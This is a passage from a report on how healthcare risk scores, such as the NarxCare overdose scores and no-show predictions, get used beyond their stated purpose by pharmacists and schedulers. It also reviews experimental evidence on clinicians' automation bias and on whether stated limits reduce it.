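The ruling is a limited guide to health care, even within the EU. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice relied on that finding. It didn't say whether following a score 80 percent of the time would also count as drawing strongly on it. The effect on the person must also be significant. Refusing to pay for three more weeks of nursing care probably qualifies, but a phone call offering the bus driver a checkup almost certainly doesn't. The court was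 also worried about a gap that arises when two separate organizations are involved. A hospital that scores its own patients is already responsible for the whole process, so the usual question would be whether its staff had any real part in the decision.

The ruling doesn't ban scoring either. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The conditions are stricter for health data. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorized credit scores.

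Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organizations judging whether involvement is meaningful have to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The act doesn't set a minimum review time or rate of disagreement for a person's involvement to count as meaningful.

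## Flags used beyond their stated purpose by pharmacists and schedulers

People use a flag beyond its purpose when they apply it in a way its written purpose doesn't cover, while the model stays the same. An insurer does this when it ends coverage on a predicted day. The user, the decision or the stakes may change, and often all three do.

Suppose the outreach nurses email the heart-failure list to the health system's pharmacy, and a pharmacist refuses to fill the retired bus driver's prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller because such drugs can make heart failure worse. The score is as accurate as it was when the nurses used it, but its errors can now do more harm. If the pharmacy did this to all 2,000 flagged people, about 1,700 who were not going to be admitted to hospital could lose a painkiller, whereas the nurses would only have phoned them.

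Using a flag beyond its stated purpose differs from model error because it can happen even when the score is perfectly calibrated. It also differs from a new use that the committee has approved, because nobody assessed the consequences of a false flag at a pharmacy counter before pharmacists received the list by email.

### An overdose score at the counter

US states keep databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, of the opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. One aim is to catch "doctor shopping", where a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors who don't know about each other. A company called Bamboo Health runs these databases for more than 40 states and territories. According to its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers also use NarxCare, its software for turning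 the records into scores. State law often requires prescribers or pharmacists to check the database before they supply a controlled drug, so many of them see the scores whether or not they want them.

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes two kinds of score. One kind, the Narx Scores, summarizes a patient's exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. For the narcotic score, the software calculates the patient's percentile rank on prescribers, pharmacies, opioid dose, sedative dose and overlapping prescriptions, over four periods from 60 days to two years. It averages these percentiles, giving opioid dose triple weight and overlaps double weight, and then appends the number of active prescriptions as the last digit. A patient with a weighted average of 63 and two active narcotic prescriptions gets a score of 632.

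The Overdose Risk Score also runs from 000 to 999 and comes from a logistic regression, the same kind of model as Hilltop's. The company trained it on data from more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died of unintentional overdoses between 2013 and 2016, and 500,000 patients who didn't.

A history of medication for opioid addiction has the largest weight of the ten inputs, at 30 percent. These drugs protect patients from overdose while they take them, so a patient can get a higher score for being in treatment. Being male counts for 16 percent. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man whose record shows one testosterone prescription in the past year scores 320. If the software lacks the data to calculate a score, it displays 000, which a hurried pharmacist could easily mistake for the lowest risk.

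### What the company says the score is for

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) described the overdose score as an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death". A year later, the manual stated that the score "does not predict" such a death and measures how closely a patient's record resembles those of people who died. The change is mostly in wording, since every risk score is based on such a resemblance. The manual also states that the score gives no specific diagnostic or treatment output and isn't for time-critical decisions. This language closely follows FDA's conditions for software that falls outside device regulation.

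The company's materials are less consistent about what staff may do with a score. An early patient leaflet, Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, states that the scores are "NOT intended to be a basis for any clinical decision". The 2024 manual tells prescribers and pharmacists to evaluate the score in prescribing and dispensing decisions, but not to use it as the "sole justification". In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar conflict between marketing materials that mentioned only raising awareness and user guides that recommended actions for particular score ranges.

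A rule against using a flag as the "sole justification" for a decision is also nearly impossible to violate. A pharmacist who refuses a prescription can almost always cite another reason, such as the patient paying cash or living across town.

### Patients who were told their score was too high

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault, who has chronic pain from several conditions, asked a nurse practitioner in Fort Wayne, Indiana, for pain relief while she waited for a scan before a hip replacement. She recalls being told, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics", according to *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, a KFF Health News story republished by LAist. UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* describes another patient, whose doctor told her he couldn't prescribe pain medicine because an algorithm had identified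 her as at high risk of overdose.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has warned that some practices have dropped patients because of information in the state databases. These patients may lose their medication suddenly, and rapid dose changes can raise the risk of withdrawal, depression and suicide. Lynn Webster of the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit that works on access to pain treatment, argues in Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* that punitive responses to overestimated risk could increase overdoses.

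These accounts can't show how often scores lead to refusals, and a clinician who has already decided against an opioid may find it easier to blame a number. But the patients describe refusals based on scores, which Bamboo Health's training materials "very specifically advise" against, according to its *NarxCare® and Patients*. The company suggests that patients in this position talk to the provider who refused them.

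There is a serious case for closer monitoring. US overdose deaths rose from 8.2 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 32.6 in 2022, and doctors had prescribed opioids far too freely. Andrew Kolodny, a longtime critic of opioid prescribing, told UNC Media Hub that prescribing has become more cautious because the medical community is realizing it made "a terrible mistake". Pharmacists also have their own legal duty to refuse controlled-drug prescriptions that have no legitimate medical purpose. They can't meet that duty without looking at a patient's history, and a score helps them find the worrying records faster.

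Bamboo Health says that its scoring does not use race, insurance or payment method, and that patients who get stable doses from few prescribers should have low Narx Scores even if those doses are very high. It also rejects a claim in *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, that the scoring draws on court records and histories of sexual trauma.

The manual gives two possible innocent explanations for a high score. In its example, a man with back pain has seen 17 prescribers in a year and has a narcotic score of 671. He may attend a clinic with many prescribers, or he may have trouble getting care and rely on emergency departments. A pharmacist couldn't tell which from the score alone, but could find out by phoning the clinic.

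### How well the overdose score works

The manual reports a precision (positive predictive value) of 73 percent from the company's test of the current model in a second state. A pharmacist could misread this as a 73 percent chance that a high-scoring customer will die of an overdose. The manual's next lines show that about 30 of the roughly 1,730 people who scored 500 or more had died. That is 1.7 percent, only slightly above the 1.3 percent in the whole sample.

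The figure of 73 percent seems to describe an artificial group in which half the people had died. The manual doesn't explain the calculation, but a prevalence of 50 percent, with the reported sensitivity of 75 percent and specificity of 73 percent, gives almost the same result. At the sample's actual prevalence of 1.3 percent, the figure would be about 3 percent. It would be lower still among a pharmacy's ordinary customers, because overdose deaths are much rarer among them than in the sample, which the company assembled around such deaths.

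The model also lost most of its predictive power outside the state where the company trained it. There, about 12 percent of the people who scored 500 or more had died. The previous version did worse in the second state, with a precision of 52 percent on what appears to be the same half-and-half basis, where guessing would give 50 percent. Bamboo Health explained that illicit opioids, which the databases don't record, had become a much larger cause of death and more patients were taking addiction medication.

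In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the older model from its published inputs, using California's database and a national set of insurance claims. Their versions had a precision of 1 to 32 percent, compared with the company's 75 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that undisclosed inputs or processing, or a flaw in how the company built its samples, may explain the gap.

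A simpler explanation is how common the outcome was, at about 1 percent of patients in the California data and about 11 percent in the claims data. At those rates, the older model's published sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 3 and 27 percent, respectively, well within the range that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues also predicted addiction treatment and opioid-related illness instead of deaths, so their results are weak evidence that the company's figures are wrong and better evidence that the figures are easy to misread.

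The most favorable study, summarized in Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk*, tested the narcotic score, not the overdose score. Researchers compared the scores of 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana with their answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use, and judged the score useful as an initial screen. The result therefore supports asking a patient questions, but not turning the patient away. As of 2023, according to McElfresh and colleagues, nobody had tested whether using the overdose score improves patients' health.

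### Two petitions to FDA

In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. Bamboo Health said NarxCare was exempt from FDA regulation. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that FDA rejected the petition on July 21 as "not within the scope" of its petition process. Inside Health Policy reports that FDA promised to investigate the matter. The rejection therefore did not settle whether NarxCare is a device.

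In the spring of 2025, the Doctor Patient Forum, a group for people with pain, made a narrower request. It petitioned FDA to formally review whether NarxCare counts as a device and to make companies disclose how they calculate such scores. The petition had drawn more than 1,000 comments by May, according to a Medscape article reposted as Awesome Capital's *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025). Medscape also found that FDA's device center had denied most of the petitions it had decided since July 2024.

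FDA's January 2026 policy probably makes enforcement less likely, because it spares some risk scores whose basis a professional can review. Bamboo Health can point out that its manual lists every input and weight, but Wang and colleagues reply that users may still be unable to review the score independently. In February, Kiefer (2026) wrote in *PDMP in Practice* that the features of Alabama's program included overdose risk scores "for all patients."

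Even if NarxCare were ruled a device, FDA would not directly control how pharmacists use it. The agency could demand better studies and clearer labeling from the company, but it doesn't supervise pharmacists who refuse to fill prescriptions.

### Double booking

Schedulers use a different score, which estimates the chance that a patient will miss an appointment. Staff in the English outpatient pilot used it to offer help, but a clinic could also use it to decide whose appointment to double-book.

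| What staff may do | Effect on a patient who would have come | Effect on a patient who would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone with a reminder | One unneeded call | May remember and come |
| Offer a lift | A free ride, or a polite refusal | May be able to get there |
| Book a second patient into the slot | A longer wait if both come | None, though the doctor is busy |
| Refuse to book in advance | Loses the appointment | Loses the chance to come |

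Double booking reduces the time doctors sit idle when patients miss appointments. Suppose two patients share a 20-minute slot and each has a 40 percent chance of not coming. The doctor has nobody to see 16 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if only one patient is booked. Both patients come 36 percent of the time, and one of them then waits an extra 20 minutes. If each had only a 10 percent chance of not coming, both would come 81 percent of the time. A clinic that wants busy doctors and short average waits will therefore double-book the patients with the highest no-show scores, and those who come will wait longer than everyone else.

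*Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), by Michele Samorani and colleagues, used data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed appointments more often than others. Under standard scheduling methods combined with no-show predictions, Black patients waited about 30 percent longer than other patients. Long waits may also make people less willing to return, which would further raise their predicted no-show risk. Leaving race out of the model wouldn't reliably prevent the disparity, because a history of missed appointments contains much of the same information.

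Samorani and colleagues propose that scheduling software minimize the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than the waiting time of all patients together. In their tests, this removed the racial gap in waiting times with no significant increase in the clinic's scheduling costs. The tests used computed schedules and one clinic's data, so a clinic that adopted the method should still measure actual waits. The method also requires the software to use patients' race openly, which some health systems may not want to do or may hesitate to do for legal reasons.

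A clinic can avoid the problem more simply by using the score only to offer help. In a randomized trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in 2023, staff phoned some of the primary care patients with high no-show scores. About 33 percent of the patients assigned to get a call missed their appointments, compared with 36 percent of the others. This small benefit was largest among Black patients, the group that waited longer under double booking. Of the Black patients, 36 percent of those assigned to get a call missed their appointments, compared with 42 percent of the others.

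### Why operational staff need limits of their own

A physician who doubts a score can examine the patient or read the chart. A scheduler usually has only a name, an appointment time and a score, and can't tell whether someone missed three appointments out of carelessness or because of chemotherapy. A retail pharmacist has clinical training but may know only which drugs the patient has collected. The overdose score leaves out mental illness, lung disease and previous overdoses because the state databases don't record them, and the pharmacist often can't see that history either.

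Incentives can push staff in the same direction as the score. If a manager judges schedulers by how many slots they fill, double booking improves their figures, which don't include the extra time patients wait. A pharmacist may lose a license for filling a dangerous prescription but is unlikely to get into trouble for sending a patient away without medication. A pharmacist with a long line of customers also has little time to phone the prescriber.

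Pharmacists and schedulers may never see a statement of what the score is for. Each state decides what NarxCare displays, and pharmacies can show the scores inside their own software, separate from the manual's cautions. The standard display labels an overdose score "above average" if it falls in the top quarter of a reference population in one Mid-Atlantic state. About a quarter of that population would therefore get the label however low their actual risk, and a pharmacist can't tell from the words "above average" what to do next.

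### Limits for the pharmacy and the front desk

For the overdose score, a pharmacy chain could replace "sole justification" with a rule that an auditor can check. Before refusing a prescription, a pharmacist would have to phone the prescriber and record a reason that would be sufficient without the score. Pharmacists could still refuse a forged prescription or a dangerous combination of drugs, since neither reason depends on the score.

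The best evidence for a fixed list of actions comes from STORM, the Veterans Health Administration's opioid score. As McElfresh and colleagues explain, its developers said it was for choosing which patients' cases to review, and its screen displays suggested steps from clinical guidelines. In a randomized rollout that Kiersten Strombotne and colleagues published in 2022, patients whose cases clinicians had to review were about 22 percent less likely to die over roughly four months. They had no fewer overdoses or other serious adverse events, which makes the lower death rate hard to explain. The trial also tested the reviews and the score together, so its results can't be used to tell how much the fixed actions contributed.

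Pharmacists can also collect information that might contradict a score. *Evaluation of a Program to Screen Patients in Community Pharmacies* describes a statewide program in North Dakota in which participating pharmacies give every patient with an opioid prescription an intake form before dispensing. The form asks about family history, past substance use, other medications and illnesses, and the pharmacist then judges the patient's overdose risk. A pharmacy that uses NarxCare could do the same before anyone looks at the score.

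Restricting the display is even easier. A state can turn off the overdose score and leave the prescription history visible, so pharmacists could still spot doctor shopping. Some states already use Bamboo Health's database without NarxCare, so researchers could compare refusals and overdoses there with those in states that use NarxCare, although the states differ in many other ways. Until someone does, the main argument for hiding the score is that it added little in the second state.

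At the front desk, the software can show the permitted action, such as "Call to confirm and offer transport," and hide the risk score. The clerk then has everything needed for the call but can't use the score to choose whom to double-book. The health system also has to block automatic double-booking, because scheduling software can use a score that no employee sees.

Audits have less evidence behind them than the other controls, but they are cheap. A pharmacy chain could count refusals by store and by score, then check a sample to see whether the pharmacist called the prescriber. It would first have to record refusals, since stores may keep no record of patients they turn away. A clinic already has appointment and arrival times, so it can compare how long Black patients and other patients wait after they check in.

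## How strongly automated advice sways staff

Pharmacists and schedulers often can't see enough of a patient's history to contradict a risk score. Researchers have tested how often physicians and nurses, who usually can, follow incorrect software advice.

### Measuring the pull of advice

Software may usually be right, so frequent agreement with it doesn't prove automation bias. To tell over-reliance from justified agreement, an experiment has to compare the decisions staff make with no advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice.

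*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested how automated alerts affected prescribing by 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system, and each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the system correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In three others, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining three, the students knew that no software was checking.

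| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omissions. But when the software was running and missed the dangerous drug, the students did much worse than with no software at all, even though the program included a drug reference and they had been told to double-check every alert against it. The effects would probably differ in size for working physicians using a commercial product, because the participants were students, no real patient was at risk, and the software was wrong in half the cases where it ran.

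### Helpful and harmful switches

In a simpler design, each person decides, sees the advice, and decides again. Researchers can then count harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, separately from helpful switches in the other direction.

Suppose a nurse reads 100 charts and decides which patients need a clinic visit this week. The nurse then sees the software's suggestion for each patient and may change the decision. The software is right about 80 of the patients.

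| | Software right (80) | Software wrong (20) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse right before the advice | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Helpful switches | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Harmful switches | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nurse right after the advice | 68 | 9 | 77 |

The nurse's accuracy rises from 70 to 77 percent, but five patients get a worse decision than they would have without the software. A hospital that measured only accuracy would call the software a success and miss those five cases. If the software were right about only 60 patients and the nurse switched at the same rates, there would be 9 helpful switches and 10 harmful ones, and the nurse's accuracy would fall from 70 to 69 percent.

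The five harmful switches are 5 percent of all cases, 25 percent of the cases where the software was wrong, and 36 percent of the cases where the software was wrong and the nurse had been right. Studies can use any of these denominators to report a "rate of automation bias", so 5 percent in one study may reflect stronger bias than 20 percent in another.

In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners to each prescribe for 20 invented patients, before and after seeing advice that was right 70 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 percent. After seeing the advice, they switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1 percent of the 520 cases, and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2 percent.

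The harmful-switch rate was only 5.2 percent partly because most of the advice was right and the doctors' first answers were wrong about half the time, so relatively few cases combined a right first answer with wrong advice. If the doctors' first answers were equally accurate in cases with right and wrong advice, they abandoned about 34 percent of their right answers when the advice was wrong and corrected about 38 percent of their wrong answers when it was right, which means they were almost as willing to change their minds for bad advice as for good.

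### Early findings

Researchers first noticed automation bias in aviation, and medical studies followed slowly. *Black Box Warning* describes one in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. Some of the patients then got heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they didn't need. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes another early study, in which wrong prompts from mammogram software made readers miss cancers they had found without the software.

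A 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed harmful switches as the standard measure of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report that the medical studies in that review found harmful-switch rates between 6 and 11 percent. They also cite a pooled estimate from this early research that wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26 percent more likely. That is a relative increase, so a clinician who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong unaided would get about 25 wrong if given wrong advice.

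The evidence behind such estimates was thin. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, searched research from 1983 to 2015 and found 40 suitable studies, six of them in health care. Few of the 40 reported a statistical test against a control condition.

The most quoted numbers come from a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

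These drops are large, but the higher figures are for mammograms with correct suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the wrong ratings the radiologists would have made unaided. Some of the 12 mammograms may just have been hard to rate.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested language-model advice in the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult both ordinary reference sources and ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

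*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 percent of each group consulted the AI. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers for diagnosis, reasoning and next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

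The loss on the altered cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some of that gap comes from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

In a 2026 study, Rosbach and colleagues first asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate without AI help what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. The study counted an answer as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, the share of tumor cells needed for one kind of DNA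 test.

The AI reduced the average error from about 14 to 12 percentage points. But among 560 aided estimates, Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 harmful switches toward a wrong prediction (7 percent) and 29 helpful ones. An AI can therefore improve estimates on average while moving more of them to the wrong side of a decision threshold than to the right side. This matters for risk scores because a threshold usually determines whether anyone calls the patient.

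Part of the 7 percent may have nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who answers 24 percent one week could easily answer 26 percent two weeks later, and nobody in the study did the task twice without AI help, so that variation wasn't measured.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved toward the AI's number. A pathologist who first estimates 20 percent, sees a prediction of 40 and settles on 30 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51. Moving halfway toward an independent and equally good estimate is sensible, so this average alone doesn't show bias. More worryingly, people still moved toward the AI's predictions when these were inaccurate, although by less.

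In a 2026 study of autism diagnosis, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent of the time when it didn't.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Staff may follow automated advice because accepting a suggestion takes less work than checking it, but the evidence for this is mixed. Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias mainly in tasks where the software's output was hard to verify. But the students in the prescribing experiment were no more prone to bias when a case had 17 pieces of information than when it had six, or when the researchers interrupted them. Lyell and colleagues also cite studies in which people looked at all the information that contradicted the software and still followed its advice, so making evidence easier to find wouldn't help them much.

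Advice can also reduce effort without the user noticing any loss of quality. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. They felt more confident and found the work easier with the chatbot, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Another proposed cause is trust built by a good record. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is ending. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this effect by starting with ten correct suggestions, but every group saw those ten, so their results can't show how much the good record contributed. Goddard found that doctors' trust in the particular tool influenced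 how often they switched, but their general trust in such tools did not.

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary tendency to go along with a second opinion, and trust in machines may not be its main cause. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians read advice that people had written, some of it labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it had. A nurse might follow a wrong note from a colleague just as readily as wrong automated advice.

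The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Participants made 19 harmful switches in each condition. However, they gave the AI's number slightly more weight under the countdown (0.54 compared with 0.48), and their harmful switches were further from the truth. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out a moderate difference in frequency. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure in a clinic, which comes from the number of patients still waiting.

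If several people share a decision, each may assume someone else has checked the software. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, summarizes experiments in which people who were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, but two-person crews were as prone to it as individuals. A health system that adds a second signature to every flag should not assume the second person will catch what the first missed.

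Experience helps somewhat. The pathologists with more years of practice gave the AI less weight. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists lost less accuracy than the beginners, but still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labeled mammograms.

### Weak effects and ignored flags

Some studies of experts find very little automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that studies disagree on whether people working in their own field show any, even when the software gives the same kind of help.

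A lung pathology trial has some of the most reassuring numbers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) analyzed 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The pathologists corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and made only 12 harmful switches toward a wrong prediction (0.2 percent). The AI was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 of them. The pathologist had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those 93, so the 93 matches alone would overstate the bias.

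Pathologists in the trial went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 32 times, and in 20 of those cases they weren't adopting a wrong prediction, which gives some idea of how much answers vary for other reasons.

But the harm was rare mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. Of its 120 wrong predictions, at most 39 were for cases that the pathologist got right unaided, and in 12 of those the pathologist switched to the wrong answer. That is at least 31 percent, close to the estimated 34 percent for Goddard's general practitioners, though with so few cases the similarity may be a coincidence. The pathologists were much safer overall because they had a better tool, and it isn't clear that they were better at resisting its mistakes.

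Clinicians also ignore correct advice from software. Researchers can measure this under-reliance as the share of wrong answers that people keep after seeing correct advice. In the example of the nurse with 100 charts, that share is 12 out of 24, or 50 percent. For Goddard's doctors it was roughly 62 percent, so they lost more from rejecting good advice than from accepting bad advice. The prescribing students overrode correct alerts about dangerous drugs in 8 percent of cases.

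Of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, ten described over-reliance or related biases. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or hesitated to use a tool. In some, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the software make a mistake, even though it performed as well as expected.

Alert fatigue is the form of under-reliance that develops when staff get too many alerts. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes how electronic records often warn nurses about sepsis in patients who clearly don't have it, and how the nurses eventually tire of the warnings. The usual measure of alert fatigue is the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss. This rate is of little use on its own, because staff are right to dismiss false alerts. Someone also has to review a sample of the dismissed alerts and judge how many deserved a response.

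Fatigue also implies that dismissals increase over time. If nurses dismissed 60 percent of flags in the first week and still dismiss 60 percent a year later, they may never have found the flags useful. If the rate rose from 20 to 60 percent while the software and the patients stayed the same, fatigue is a much better explanation. A health system can check this by plotting each nurse's dismissal rate against the number of flags the nurse has already received.

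### From single cases to a list of names

In most of these experiments, physicians or students judged an image or one written case. Even within imaging, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* treats applying the results to ultrasound as extrapolation, because the controlled evidence comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology. Applying them to nurses who work through a list of 2,000 names is a much larger extrapolation.

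A suggested diagnosis is right or wrong when it is made, but one patient's outcome can't show that a risk score was wrong. To count harmful switches for a risk list, researchers would need a different standard, such as whether a full assessment finds that the patient needs care.

Nurses also have more time, since they can work through the list over several weeks, so they should find it easier to notice that a flag is out of date. However, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially strong when a case is ambiguous or the condition is uncommon. Both apply to most people on the heart-failure list.

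The outreach nurses are probably more likely to make errors of omission. Of the people the software flags, 85 percent have no admission within the year, so nurses will speak to many patients who seem fine and will learn to doubt the flags. Of the people it doesn't flag, 99.3 percent have no admission. If staff trust the software more when it has usually been right, they will come to trust the absence of a flag far more than a flag, even though most of the year's admissions come from the unflagged group. The experiments give some support for this. The prescribing students missed more dangerous drugs when the software raised no alert than when they had no software, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine classes a case as normal.

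Staff show automation bias when, for example, a patient calls about swollen ankles and they give the complaint less attention because the patient has no flag. Staff who never see the scores can't make this mistake. A nurse who phones only the people on the list isn't showing automation bias, since calling those people is the job.

Staff are more likely to follow a wrong flag (an error of commission) when it has been turned into a label that looks like a clinical finding, as frailty flags were when English practices coded them in batches. The risk is also higher among staff who can't check the flag, such as many retail pharmacists.

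The EAGLE trial offers more direct evidence on these predictions from real health systems. The extra heart scans for flagged patients came to less than one per 100 patients overall. If clinicians had widely treated an unflagged ECG as reassurance, they would have ordered fewer scans for everyone else, and the total would have fallen noticeably. The total barely changed, so the trial shows no sign of a large omission effect, although it could have missed a small one. About half of the flags, however, led to no scan.

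By contrast, physicians at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied barely corrected the biased ranking, if at all, though over-reliance is only one possible explanation.

Nurses and care managers may behave differently from physicians because their rules often give them less freedom to depart from a list. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a 2026 review, reports that studies of decision support found inappropriate prioritization and varying agreement with professional judgment. It also warns against treating performance on written cases as evidence that a tool is safe in routine care.

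The health system in the worked example could test its own staff for omission before giving them the list. It could write realistic phone messages from unflagged patients with worrying symptoms and ask nurses how soon each patient should be seen. Half the messages, chosen at random, would appear next to the words "no heart-failure flag" and half with no mention of the score. The test would need about 200 responses in each group, and more if each nurse answered many messages, to have a good chance of detecting a drop in same-day referrals from 90 to 80 percent.

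## Whether explicit limits reduce automation bias

The purpose statement for the heart-failure score tells nurses that a flag is not a diagnosis and that a missing flag does not rule out heart failure. Health systems, vendors and regulators write such limits partly because they expect staff to lean on the software less as a result. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. Staff over-rely on software partly because they misread what its output means.
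2. A stated limit corrects the misreading.
3. Staff who read the output correctly make different decisions.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm from true flags that staff now ignore.

If any of these is false, a written limit may still help an auditor, but it won't protect patients from automation bias. Whether a limit reduces automation bias also depends on what kind of limit it is. The table gives an example of each of four kinds for the heart-failure score.

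| Kind of limit | What the nurse would see |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "This score can be wrong. It is not a diagnosis." |
| Descriptive wording | "About 12 in 100 similar patients had an admission within a year," in place of "Book a heart scan" |
| Withholding | No score when the model is unsure, for example because the records have gaps |
| Judging first | The score, but only after the nurse has read the chart and chosen a next step |

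Researchers have tested all four, mostly on suggested answers to single cases.

### Do staff misread the output?

Some clearly do. The English practices that batch-coded frailty treated a score as a diagnosis, even though their contract required clinical judgment.

But people also follow wrong advice when they know roughly how often the software fails. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to classify images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 samples. Students who had received no information about its accuracy estimated afterwards that 22 percent of its advice had been wrong, slightly above the true 17 percent, yet they had misclassified 29 percent of the samples on which it was wrong. They made the estimate at the end, so some may have noticed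 the errors too late. Even so, people who know a tool's overall error rate still have to work out which pieces of advice are wrong.

Lack of skill is another cause of automation bias that a label can't fix. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, Gaube and colleagues' account of their own experiment, reports that wrong advice misled physicians more when they had less expertise in the task. A disclaimer can remind less expert physicians to check the advice, but they may not be able to.

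The first premise is therefore most plausible for risk scores, because staff can easily mistake a patient's chance of hospital admission for a finding of disease. It is much less plausible for suggested diagnoses, which hardly anyone misreads.

### Disclaimers, responsibility statements and training

Few studies have tested disclaimers directly, especially with clinicians. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments with non-clinicians. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples the AI got wrong.

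| Message at the start | Participants | Errors without the message | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | Students | 29% | 13% |
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | Students | 29% | 20% |
| General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 198 people online | About 30% | About 17% |
| The same general warning, repeated in a new experiment | 165 people online | 35% | 32% |

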